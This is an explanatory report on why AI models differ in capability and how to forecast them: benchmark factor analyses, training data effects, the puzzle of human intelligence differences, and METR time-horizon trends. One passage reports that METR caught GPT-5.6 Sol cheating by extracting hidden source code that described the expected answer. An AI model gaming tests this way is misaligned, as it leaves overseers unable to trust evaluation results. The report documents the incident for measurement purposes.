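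Researchers who applied the psychologists' methods to language models in 2023 disagreed on the number of factors. Ilić found a single factor that explained 85% of the variation on two leaderboards. Burnell and colleagues found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, which together explained 82% on another. The *ADELE technical blog* treats this conflict as a sign that the data don't yet meet the preconditions for such an analysis, one of which is that the tests cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for humans, and AI systems may need a different one.

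The two results conflict less than they seem to. A general factor can coexist with several narrower ones, as in most modern theories of human intelligence. Ruan and colleagues found one large component and two small ones. The number of factors also depends on the models and tests in the sample. A bigger problem for the analogy is that we can't tell from either result what the factor is.

A factor describes differences between the members of a group, and it needn't correspond to any one thing inside each member. Among children aged 4 to 14, for example, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed all correlate because all three increase with age. A factor analysis would find a strong common factor, even though no single ability underlies all three. Training compute could similarly produce a common factor among language models. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people with others of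 the same age, but most samples of language models include models trained with very different amounts of compute.

Models also have more in common than scale, because their developers read the same papers, use much of the same web text and try to improve on the same benchmarks. Models in the same family share nearly everything, so the 77 models in Ruan and colleagues' main sample are far from independent.

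Even among people of the same age, a common factor doesn't prove that there is a common ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose there are a thousand independent skills, and every test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will then share about half their skills, so people's scores on them will correlate at about 0.5, even though no general ability exists. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues has the same consequence. If larger networks just learn more skills from one long list, scores on all tests that draw on many parts of it will rise together.

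The Claudiness analysis describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results everywhere. In the contingent explanation, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either case. AlphaGo fits the contingent explanation, since it played go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep explanation, because training them only to predict web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

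Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on agents and coding did not also produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics. This inference is reasonable but weak, since a general ability could still explain most of the scores, with extra work on coding explaining the rest.

To help decide between the deep and contingent views, researchers could take many models with about the same training compute and see how much of the common factor is left. Adding more models of all sizes to a factor analysis won't settle the question. A better test would be an experiment that trains copies of one model further on a single skill, such as chess problems or tax law, and measures whether scores on unrelated tests rise. They should rise if the deep view is right but hardly move if the contingent view is. Epoch AI also suggests checking whether an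 unusual benchmark correlates with the general factor, but developers publish so little about their training data that outsiders can't tell which benchmarks are unusual.

### Training data

Experiments in which the researcher controls the recipe can separate causes that public models mix together. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied how the loss on one kind of text is related to the loss on another. They trained 88 models on each of six data sets, which ranged from pure web text to pure computer code. They then paired the models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens, and found that their losses followed a shifted power law:

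L₁ − E₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ

L₀ is the loss of a model trained and tested on the first data set, L₁ is the loss of the paired model on the second, and E₀ and E₁ are the lower limits on these losses for any model. The fitted curves extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times more compute.

The exponent κ was always between 0.88 and 1.13, so the removable losses on any two data sets fell at similar rates as models grew. The factor K varied more. Between SmolLM Corpus, a general collection, and Proof Pile 2, a mathematical one, it was 0.55 in one direction and 1.72 in the other. Two models with the same size and compute can therefore have very different losses only because one kind of text is easier to predict, and comparing those losses would not show which model is better.

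A model's performance on text unlike its training data matters more for users. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the same model on both kinds of text and found that a similar formula held, but with a wider range of exponents and a different floor. The new floor is the loss a model would have on the other text after learning the training text perfectly. An exponent above 1 means diminishing returns. With K = 1 and κ = 2, for instance, reducing the removable loss on the training text from 1.0 to 0.8 lowers the loss on the other text by 0.36, while reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers it by only 0.12. They found diminishing returns when models trained on text with little or no code had to predict code. On downstream tasks the exponent was often below 1, so each further reduction in pretraining loss helped more than the last.

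In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test which design and training choices change this relation, varying one at a time. Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or the architecture shifted it only a little, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings made almost no difference.

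Part of their data comes close to the ideal comparison for models of equal compute. They trained two architectures, Llama, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which handles long texts in a quite different way, on three collections of text. All six models had about 420 million parameters and had seen about 8 billion tokens. Their average losses on the correct answers to five sets of benchmark questions were:

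| Training text | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Changing the training text changed the loss by up to 0.87, compared with at most 0.16 for changing the architecture. A difference of 0.87 means that the models trained on educational pages assigned the correct answers more than twice as much probability, as a geometric average. The architecture may still matter slightly, because Mamba did better on the questions even though both FineWeb-Edu models had the same loss, 2.90, on text like their training data. A smaller pair of models showed a gap of about the same size.

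Lourie and colleagues cite this work for the claim that models with the same data and the same loss have the same abilities, but its measurements are narrower than that. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared losses on the correct answers, while multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. On ARC Challenge, one Mamba model's loss fell along a smooth curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance. They also trained only small models and studied only ordinary pretraining. They mention other work in which adding layers to a model during training changed its accuracy at a given loss.

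Within those limits, the result explains a good deal about differences between model families. A better architecture lets a developer reach a given loss with less compute, while better data changes how well a model with that loss performs on tasks. Ruan and colleagues' efficiency constants combine both effects, so they don't show whether architecture or data put Qwen ahead of Llama 2.

### GPT-5 and the later stages of training

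For years, each new GPT model used much more training compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year, though the exact amounts are uncertain. Its explanation is that OpenAI put its effort into post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and applied them to a smaller model.

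GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4.5, although ranking them by compute would put GPT-4.5 first. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. The 0.56 gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about what the best models were gaining in a year. Even o1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5, at 2.16.

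The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* drew a trend line through eight Llama 3 models released within eight months of one another and used it to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain over GPT-4 from ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it. The check is rough because the Llama models aren't OpenAI's, but it suggests that pretraining gave the return expected from scaling laws and that post-training had become a more efficient way to improve.

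It had also become a way for a smaller model to win. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. (Transformer is a news site about AI.)

Plotting score against total training compute treats pretraining and post-training operations as equivalent, and the GPT-5 case shows how misleading that can be. The comparison also reflects more than training, because GPT-5 at its high setting reasons at length before it answers and so uses more computation during the test.

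### Test conditions

Even the prompt can change how far apart two models are. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for GSM8K with and without chain-of-thought prompting. From their formulas, the expected scores are:

| Capability, as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2% | 3% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7% | 19% |
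| 10^24 FLOP | 18% | 64% |

The prompt barely changes the weakest model's score but adds 46 points to the strongest model's. The last two models are 11 points apart without the prompt and 45 points apart with it.

The software around a model can also affect its score. When a test requires a series of actions, a program called a harness passes each situation to the model and carries out the actions it outputs. For example, a model might score 60% with a standard harness and 90% with one that its developer designed for it.

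Both scores would be valid. The 60% is fairer to compare with other developers' scores, if all the models were tested with the standard harness. The 90% is closer to what customers using the developer's own software could expect. But comparing one developer's score on its own harness with another's on the standard one could produce a 30-point gap unrelated to training.

Repeating the test can remove random measurement error but not an effect like this, because the same harness helps or hinders the model every time. The effect is also present in the data behind general factors. Ho and colleagues ran some benchmarks themselves with consistent settings, but many of their scores came from outside sources that generally used different harnesses for different models. If developers tend to test their own models with the software that suits them best, some of what looks like a difference between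 model families is a difference between harnesses. Measuring how much would require running the same models under several harnesses and comparing the residuals.

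## The puzzle of large differences between human minds

People whose brains are nearly the same size can differ a lot in ability, much as AI models of the same size do. In 2022, Beren Millidge argued that scaling laws make the human differences hard to explain. Millidge offered four possible explanations but wasn't confident in any of them, and readers suggested others.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

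1. Neural networks improve slowly as they grow.
2. Brains follow a similar law across species, with neurons in the role of parameters.
3. Human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two, and people's experience, the counterpart of training data, doesn't vary much either.
4. People differ greatly in what they can do, and those who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others.

The first three premises imply that people should be nearly equal in ability, which conflicts with the fourth.

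In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the size-dependent part of the loss has an exponent of about 0.35. If brains followed the same curve, making a brain 20% larger would reduce this part by about 6% (1.2^−0.35 ≈ 0.94), and doubling the brain would reduce it by 22%. For a language model of Chinchilla's size, 20% more parameters would lower the total loss of 1.97 by only 0.005. Nobody has measured the exponent for brains, so these figures only illustrate how flat such a curve is.

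Millidge supports the fourth premise by pointing to people with IQs three standard deviations above average, about one person in 740. Millidge credits them with the vast majority of intellectual advances but gives no figures for this.

### Do brains follow a scaling law across species?

When a reader challenged the second premise, Millidge cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who has counted the neurons in many species' brains. Her work supports a law that within each order of mammals, such as rodents or primates, species with larger brains have more neurons. Larger brains usually have less densely packed neurons, but *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that density drops less in primates. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain fits the rules for primates and is remarkable only for its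 total number of neurons.

But these laws describe how brains are built, and the argument needs a law about what brains can do. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. All but about 6 billion were in the cerebellum, which is important for controlling movement. We could save a law based on neuron count by counting only neurons in the cerebral cortex, but that rule would need a new test because we would have chosen it after seeing the exception.

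Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, report 15 billion neurons in the neocortex (most of the cerebral cortex) of the harbour porpoise. They also report a study of 94 Danish adults whose counts ranged from 14.7 to 32.0 billion, so the porpoise had slightly more than the lowest human count. But estimates vary with the counting method, and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion for humans and 6 to 11 billion for other large-brained animals such as whales and elephants.

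Direct tests of ability show a similar pattern. Nautilus' *The paradox of the elephant brain* describes a test of self-control in many species. Total brain volume was the best predictor of success, but the Asian elephant, which had the largest brain, failed badly. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* concludes that even in primates, the evidence that neuron counts drive cognitive performance remains ambiguous. The second premise is therefore a rough trend with large exceptions. Without a common scale of ability for different species, nobody can say whether the trend is a power law.

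### Brain size and test scores among people

The Danish counts also qualify the third premise, since the highest was 2.2 times the lowest. This hardly affects the argument, because with an exponent of 0.35, even those two people would differ by only 24% in the size-dependent part of the loss.

Many studies have used MRI scans to measure the link between brain volume and intelligence. The first, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 students, but later estimates were mostly much lower. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015), by Jakob Pietschnig and others, combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. The researchers concluded that earlier publications had overestimated the link, partly because small and non-significant results often went unreported.

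At a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for 0.24², or about 6%, of the variance in test scores. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and among people with the same brain volume the standard deviation would still be 14.6.

Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided publication bias by registering their analysis in advance. They used scans of 13,608 adults in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and adjusted for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry. The correlation between brain volume and test scores was 0.19, and brain volume explained about 2% of the variance in scores beyond what the other variables explained. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume was associated with scores 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points. The test was crude, with 13 questions in two minutes, and correcting for its unreliability raises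 the correlation to as much as 0.25.

Some estimates are higher. *Brain Volume and Intelligence* reanalysed part of the 2015 data, giving more weight to the quality of the intelligence tests, and favoured about 0.40. However, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) again found 0.24 in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, which combined 194 samples with over 26,000 people. They also repeated the analysis under many defensible choices of data and method, and three quarters of the results were no higher than 0.26. Even a correlation of 0.40 would leave 84% of the variance unexplained.

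Brain volume could be a poor measure of neuron number within a species, in which case these studies would understate the importance of neurons. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues, 2015) examined 19 male mice of the same age. The heaviest brain weighed 1.33 times as much as the lightest, while the number of neurons varied by a factor of 1.63. Brain mass and neuron number were only weakly related, because mice with more neurons tended to have smaller cells. *Neuronal and non-neuronal scaling across brain regions* found that brain size explained about 29% of the variation in cell numbers among chickens.

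If the chicken figure held for people and brain volume were related to ability only through the number of neurons, the correlation between neuron number and test scores would be 0.24/√0.29, or about 0.45. Neuron number would then account for 20% of the variance in scores, which is considerable, but the other 80% would come from something else.

### Why a law can hold across species and explain little within one

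One reader replied to Millidge that comparisons between species use averages, which cancel out most individual differences. Training the same network at several sizes isolates the effect of size, but human brains also differ in many other ways, as if every training run had slightly different settings and slightly faulty hardware.

Suppose, for example, that an animal's score rises with the logarithm of its brain volume, that volumes within a species have a standard deviation of about 10%, and that volume and score correlate at 0.24. A brain 10% larger than average then adds about 0.24 standard deviations to the score, while all the other factors together have a standard deviation of 0.97. A second species with brains three times as large will have an average score about 2.6 standard deviations higher. If we test 100 animals from each species, the other factors will typically move each average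 by only 0.1 standard deviations. Size therefore explains most of the difference between the species' averages but little of the variation within each species, even though a given percentage increase in size has the same effect in both cases.

The other factors cancel only if they are unrelated to species, which isn't always true. Primates pack their neurons more densely than other mammals with similarly sized brains, and averaging over more animals won't remove that difference.

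Two traits may also be related across groups because of something that differs between the groups but not within them. Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, raised tilapia that had hatched at almost the same time in tanks of 15, 30, 60 or 120 fish. Fish from less crowded tanks grew larger and had larger brains with more neurons. But among fish from the same tank, those with more neurons had them more densely packed and did not have larger brains. Crowding changed brain size and neuron number together, but it did not vary among fish in the same tank.

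The weak correlation in people is therefore compatible with a scaling law for brains, but something other than size must explain most of the large differences between people.

### Are the differences as large as they look?

Millidge's first two solutions keep the prediction that people differ little in loss, and explain why they might still seem very different. One is that a small fall in loss makes many more tasks possible. As a system approaches the lowest possible loss, the patterns it has left to learn become subtler, and difficult tasks may require those patterns. Chinchilla, for example, did much better than Gopher on MMLU, although its loss was only slightly lower.

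Millidge suggests that this effect could exactly offset the flatness of the scaling law. If the number of tasks a brain can do were proportional to (removable loss)^(−1/0.35), and all removable loss depended on size, then a brain 20% larger could do 20% more tasks. A related reply is that achievement may vary much more than ability. If each additional standard deviation of ability tripled output, someone three standard deviations above the mean would produce 27 times as much as an average person.

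But a steep curve magnifies differences without changing their order. If ability depended only on brain size, brain size would predict people's rank on any good test, however steep the curve was. In fact, it predicts rank poorly. So the first solution can explain why a small difference in loss has large consequences, but the difference itself must come mainly from something other than brain size.

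The second solution is that human differences are small and only look large because of how we measure them. Suppose there are 1,000 mental tasks, of which everyone can do 900 and nobody can do 80. On a test of the other 20, one person might score 5 and another 15, a threefold difference, although their totals of 905 and 915 differ by about 1%. Makers of intelligence tests do choose questions on which people differ. The IQ scale also fixes the standard deviation at 15 points, so the scores would be the same if all the real differences were halved.

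Millidge thinks this is only part of the answer, because people differ on important tasks such as inventing new technology. Ten extra tasks may be a small or a large difference, depending on which tasks they are. This solution also doesn't explain why brain size plays only a weak role, since even small differences would need a cause.

### Noise, settings and architecture

Millidge's third solution is that harmful mutations cause the differences. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, and people who carry more of them may have brains that work less well at the same size. The sum of many small effects would also produce the bell curve that test scores follow.

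Millidge guesses that the mutations make signals between neurons noisier, which would harm long chains of thought much more than quick judgements. If noise lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%, performance on a one-step task would hardly change, but the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake would fall from 61% to 36%. Noise should also slow people's reactions, because a noisy signal takes longer to interpret.

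Some evidence fits this. In Nave and colleagues' data, people with slower reactions tended to score lower on a general measure of ability (though reaction time was one of the four tests in that measure), while brain volume was almost unrelated to reaction time. They also cite estimates that intelligence is highly heritable but has a genetic correlation of only about 0.3 with brain volume. Squaring this gives 9%, so most of the genetic variation in intelligence appears to be unrelated to brain size. But this evidence doesn't show that the relevant genes are harmful mutations or act through noise, because genes that affect how fast the brain learns could produce the same pattern.

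If the mutation account is right, a brain with no harmful mutations would be more capable than any that has existed. Forecasts that use the human brain's size to estimate when AI will match it might then be estimating when AI will be more capable than any actual person.

The fourth solution is that people's brains have different architectures, and so different constants in their scaling laws. This could explain almost any difference in intelligence between brains of the same size, and there is evidence that structure matters. In the University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs*, Pietschnig points out that men have larger brains than women on average but the same overall IQ, and that people with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, typically score below average. Millidge doubts this solution because large differences in architecture should be visible on brain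 scans and would probably come in a few distinct types, while IQ varies continuously. But differences in fine wiring could be invisible on scans and vary continuously.

Several readers proposed that the differences come from something closer to training settings. The brain has many quantities comparable to a network's learning rate, such as how the timing of signals changes the strength of a connection. Genes could adjust these slightly, which fits a bell curve, and Millidge accepted this explanation as more likely than differences in architecture. Small changes in settings have fairly little effect on large artificial networks, but Millidge suggests the brain may be less stable, partly because people choose much of their own experience and early differences can grow.

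A reader with a background in neuroscience suggested that synapses that recover 10% faster would help a brain about as much as 10% more neurons. But on the illustrative scaling law, 10% more neurons reduce the size-dependent loss by only 3%, which is too little to explain large differences between minds. To explain those, settings such as recovery speed would have to affect how well a brain learns, rather than just act like a small increase in size.

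Another reader questioned whether people's experience is so similar. A child who enjoys mathematics and thinks about it at dinner may get ten times as much practice as a classmate. With Besiroglu and colleagues' data exponent of 0.37, ten times the data would remove 57% of the data-dependent loss on that subject, far more than any plausible difference in brain size would. Such differences in practice could help explain savants, who have an extraordinary skill such as mental calculation, often alongside serious difficulties elsewhere. Millidge objects that interests can't explain why people who are good at one subject tend to be good at others. This is a fair objection to explanations based on interest in a single subject, but a general liking for hard thinking could raise scores on many tests.

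Millidge guesses that the answer combines the first and third solutions, with a little of the second. The weak correlation with brain size supports including the third, or at least some cause unrelated to size. Researchers could compare the candidates by training many networks of the same size, adding noise to some and varying the learning rate or the wiring in others. The most promising cause would produce a continuous spread of scores and a common factor across unrelated tasks.

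### What the puzzle leaves open about returns to intelligence

Millidge raised the puzzle partly because of a debate about whether an AI could improve itself very rapidly. That depends on how much more a system can achieve when it becomes slightly more intelligent, especially near the human level. People with similar brains achieve very different things, which may seem to imply that a slightly larger AI would achieve far more than its predecessor.

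This doesn't follow, because most of the variation among people has little to do with brain size. If the first solution is right, a modest increase in size could still bring large gains. If people differ mainly because of harmful mutations, the gains come from removing faults and stop when none are left, and a well-trained network may not have comparable faults. If the cause is settings or architecture, the gains depend on whether someone can find better ones. We can't use IQ scores to tell which explanation is right, because they rank people without measuring how much more one person can achieve than another.

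One reader argued that an AI no more intelligent than a person but a thousand times faster could do centuries of theoretical research in a year. Millidge replied that other steps, such as running experiments, would then hold it back. If experiments took 10% of a research project's time and could not be sped up, thinking a thousand times faster would make the whole project only about ten times faster.

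## What the variation means for forecasting capabilities

Developers and governments want to know what AI models will be able to do next year. Trends answer some versions of this question much better than others, because variation that cancels out in an average remains in a single case. Four common forecasts differ in this way:

| Forecast | What makes it uncertain |
|---|---|
| The average score of next year's leading models | The slope of the trend, and whether it will change |
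| The date when some model first passes a given level | The trend, the spread between models and the number of models |
| The score of a particular coming model | The trend, plus that model's recipe, seed and test conditions |
| Whether a particular dangerous capability will appear | All of these, plus how far one ability can depart from a model's general level |

A single model's performance is harder to predict than the average over many models, where the effects of good and bad recipes and of lucky and unlucky seeds largely cancel. A developer who has trained small models with the same recipe can often predict the model's benchmark score to within a few points, but an outsider may know little more than its expected release date.

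Outsiders therefore mostly extend trends over time, which assumes that the causes of past progress will continue. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) cites estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together they increased "effective compute" about twelvefold a year. Suppose scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow to ln 3 / ln 12, or 44% of its former speed.

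### The uncertainty of a trend and of a new model

Suppose we fit a straight line to the scores of n models, plotted by release date, and the residuals have a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the line's height at date x is

s · √(1/n + (x − m)²/S)

where m is the average release date and S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from m. For the score of a new model released at date x, the standard error is

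s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)²/S)

The 1/n term reflects uncertainty about the line's overall height, and the (x − m)² term reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further we extrapolate. The extra 1 in the second formula accounts for the new model's own residual, so the second standard error is larger than the first at every date. Even someone who knew the true line exactly wouldn't know how far the next model would fall from it.

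For example, take twelve models released two months apart, with residuals that have a standard deviation of 3 points:

| Date of the forecast | Standard error of the trend | Standard error of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the data | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Three months after the last model | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| One year after | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Two years after | 4.5 | 5.4 |

With so few models, a 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors each way. A year ahead, that is ±6.7 points for the trend and ±9.5 for a new model. Four times as many models over the same period would halve the trend's standard error to about 1.5, but would lower the new model's only to about 3.4. To forecast the average of k new models, we replace the 1 in the second formula with 1/k. For ten models a year ahead, this gives a standard error of 3.2, close to the trend's.

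These formulas assume independent residuals. Models from one developer share much of their recipe, so twelve models may provide less information than twelve independent ones would. The formulas also assume that the true trend is a straight line and will stay one, which is often the riskier assumption.

### The first model to pass a level

If the scores of ten models are normally distributed around a trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, we should expect the best model to be 1.54 standard deviations, or 4.6 points, above the trend. If the trend rises 15 points a year, it takes nearly four months to rise that far. A forecast based on the average trend will therefore be nearly four months too late in predicting when the first model will pass a given level.

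Fifteen points a year is close to the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

The lead depends more on the spread than on the number of models:

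| Number of models | Expected lead of the best one | Time gained at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points | 1.4 months |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 2.8 months |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 3.7 months |
| 20 | 5.6 points | 4.5 months |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 6.0 months |

Doubling the spread would double every lead, while going from 10 models to 20 would add only one point. But developers release their models over time, not all at once. If they released three a month with the same spread, there would be roughly a 60% chance that one passed the level at least two months before the trend did.

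Some of the top model's lead may be luck on the test. If measurement error accounts for a third of the variance, the best of ten models will still score 4.6 points above the trend on average, but its true lead will be only about 3.1. On a second, independent test, its score would typically drop by 1.5 points even though the model hadn't changed. This matters when a law or company policy depends on a threshold, since the first model to pass it will often be one whose score was raised by measurement error.

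Many capability trends use only record holders, the models that were the best in the world when they came out. Such a trend already includes the advantage of being the best of many, so adding another 4.6 points would count that advantage twice.

The objection is correct as long as the number of models and their spread stay the same. The record line then runs parallel to the average line, and we can extend it. But if the field grew from 2 competitive models to 20 over four years, the expected lead would grow from 1.7 to 5.6 points, adding about a point a year to the slope of the records. A forecaster who extends that line assumes that the field will keep growing at the same rate. A record line is also a poor guide to the next model from a typical developer, which will probably fall below it.

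### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known trend of this kind. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to establish how long each one takes. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate. In a simple form,

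probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, k sets the steepness, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds on average about half the time on two-hour tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes the group well, but it would give a poor forecast for most of these tasks individually.

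METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 101 minutes, with a 95% interval of 58 to 170. OpenAI's o3, released about five weeks earlier, had a horizon of 121 minutes, with an interval of 74 to 201. If o3 had been exactly on the trend since 2023, the forecast for Opus 4 would have been about 146 minutes. Opus 4's estimate was well below this forecast and also below o3's estimate, but the two models' intervals overlap so much that we can't tell which model was better.

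The re-estimates also changed individual models' horizons a lot. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time measured from 2023 onward fell from 165 to 131 days, and the one measured from 2024 onward fell from 109 to 89 days.

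The choice of period matters a great deal in a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 led the January table with 320 minutes. Extending each trend from there for a year gives:

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered some recent horizons, but by much less than the differences in this table. In an analysis the same month, METR (2026) concluded that the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty, and that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve generally give estimates within the published intervals.

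A pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about the human times. It allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. However, at a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when a model passes a given horizon by about five months. The reanalysis could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which could occur if stronger people attempted the harder tasks. Such an error would change the slope as well.

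### When the test reaches its limit

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of what it couldn't do. The top of the interval is over 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 16 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 131 days. A single result this uncertain can hardly show whether progress has sped up.

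Cheating caused an even larger problem in June. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts. The higher estimate is at least 24 times the lower one, a difference equal to about 20 months of progress at the same pace.

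Repeating the test wouldn't narrow this range, because the range depends on what the testers count as success. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a job honestly needs a different answer from someone who worries about what it might do to get a high score. A forecast of the model's horizon is incomplete until the forecaster says how the testers will score cheating.

### When the trend changes

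In November 2026, METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic, where it had access to unpublished data from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

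The result depends partly on which models we include. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in speed. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different subsets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well.

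These three accounts give very different forecasts. On dprkay's reading of the graph, METR's fitted slope is 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the change. A year after Mythos, the accounts would predict a further gain of about 15, 25 or 29 points. The 14-point gap between the lowest and highest forecasts is larger than the ±9.5 in the earlier example, because the formula for a new model's error assumes that the old line continues.

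The same change in slope affects the first-passage calculation. At 29 points a year, a lead of 4.6 points equals less than two months of progress. When progress is faster, a given spread in scores between models corresponds to less time, so forecasts of dates can become more precise even if forecasts of scores don't.

One developer can accelerate more than the field's average does. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only slightly above Epoch AI's figure of 14, and the two cover different periods. A forecaster would need to decide whether Anthropic is ahead of a change that other developers will also go through or has an advantage of its own.

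### One model on several trends

Claude Mythos Preview is also a good test of how far a specific ability can depart from a general index. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a critique of the alarm over METR's chart, Marcus says that the model was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam. However, the model was well above the trends fitted to earlier models on tests of hacking and other cyber skills by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tracks these trends in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

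Both findings can be true. In a simple average of 40 benchmarks, a model that scores 10 points above its usual level on four of them gains only one point overall, which is easy to miss amid the variation between models. The cyber trends measure the narrower ability directly. A government that followed only the general index might have concluded that nothing unusual had happened and missed the result that mattered most to people defending computer networks.

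Marcus also objects that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success and covers only software tasks. These are good reasons not to treat the horizon as a measure of reliable work or general intelligence. The objection is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a high success rate.

### Predictable averages, surprising specifics

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a large model's average performance is highly predictable while its specific abilities are not. One of their examples was GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition, which was below 1% for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. They thought this combination of predictability and surprise explained why companies were building such models so quickly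 without being able to anticipate the harm. Predictable improvement makes a large investment less risky, but the investor still can't foresee what the model will be able to do.

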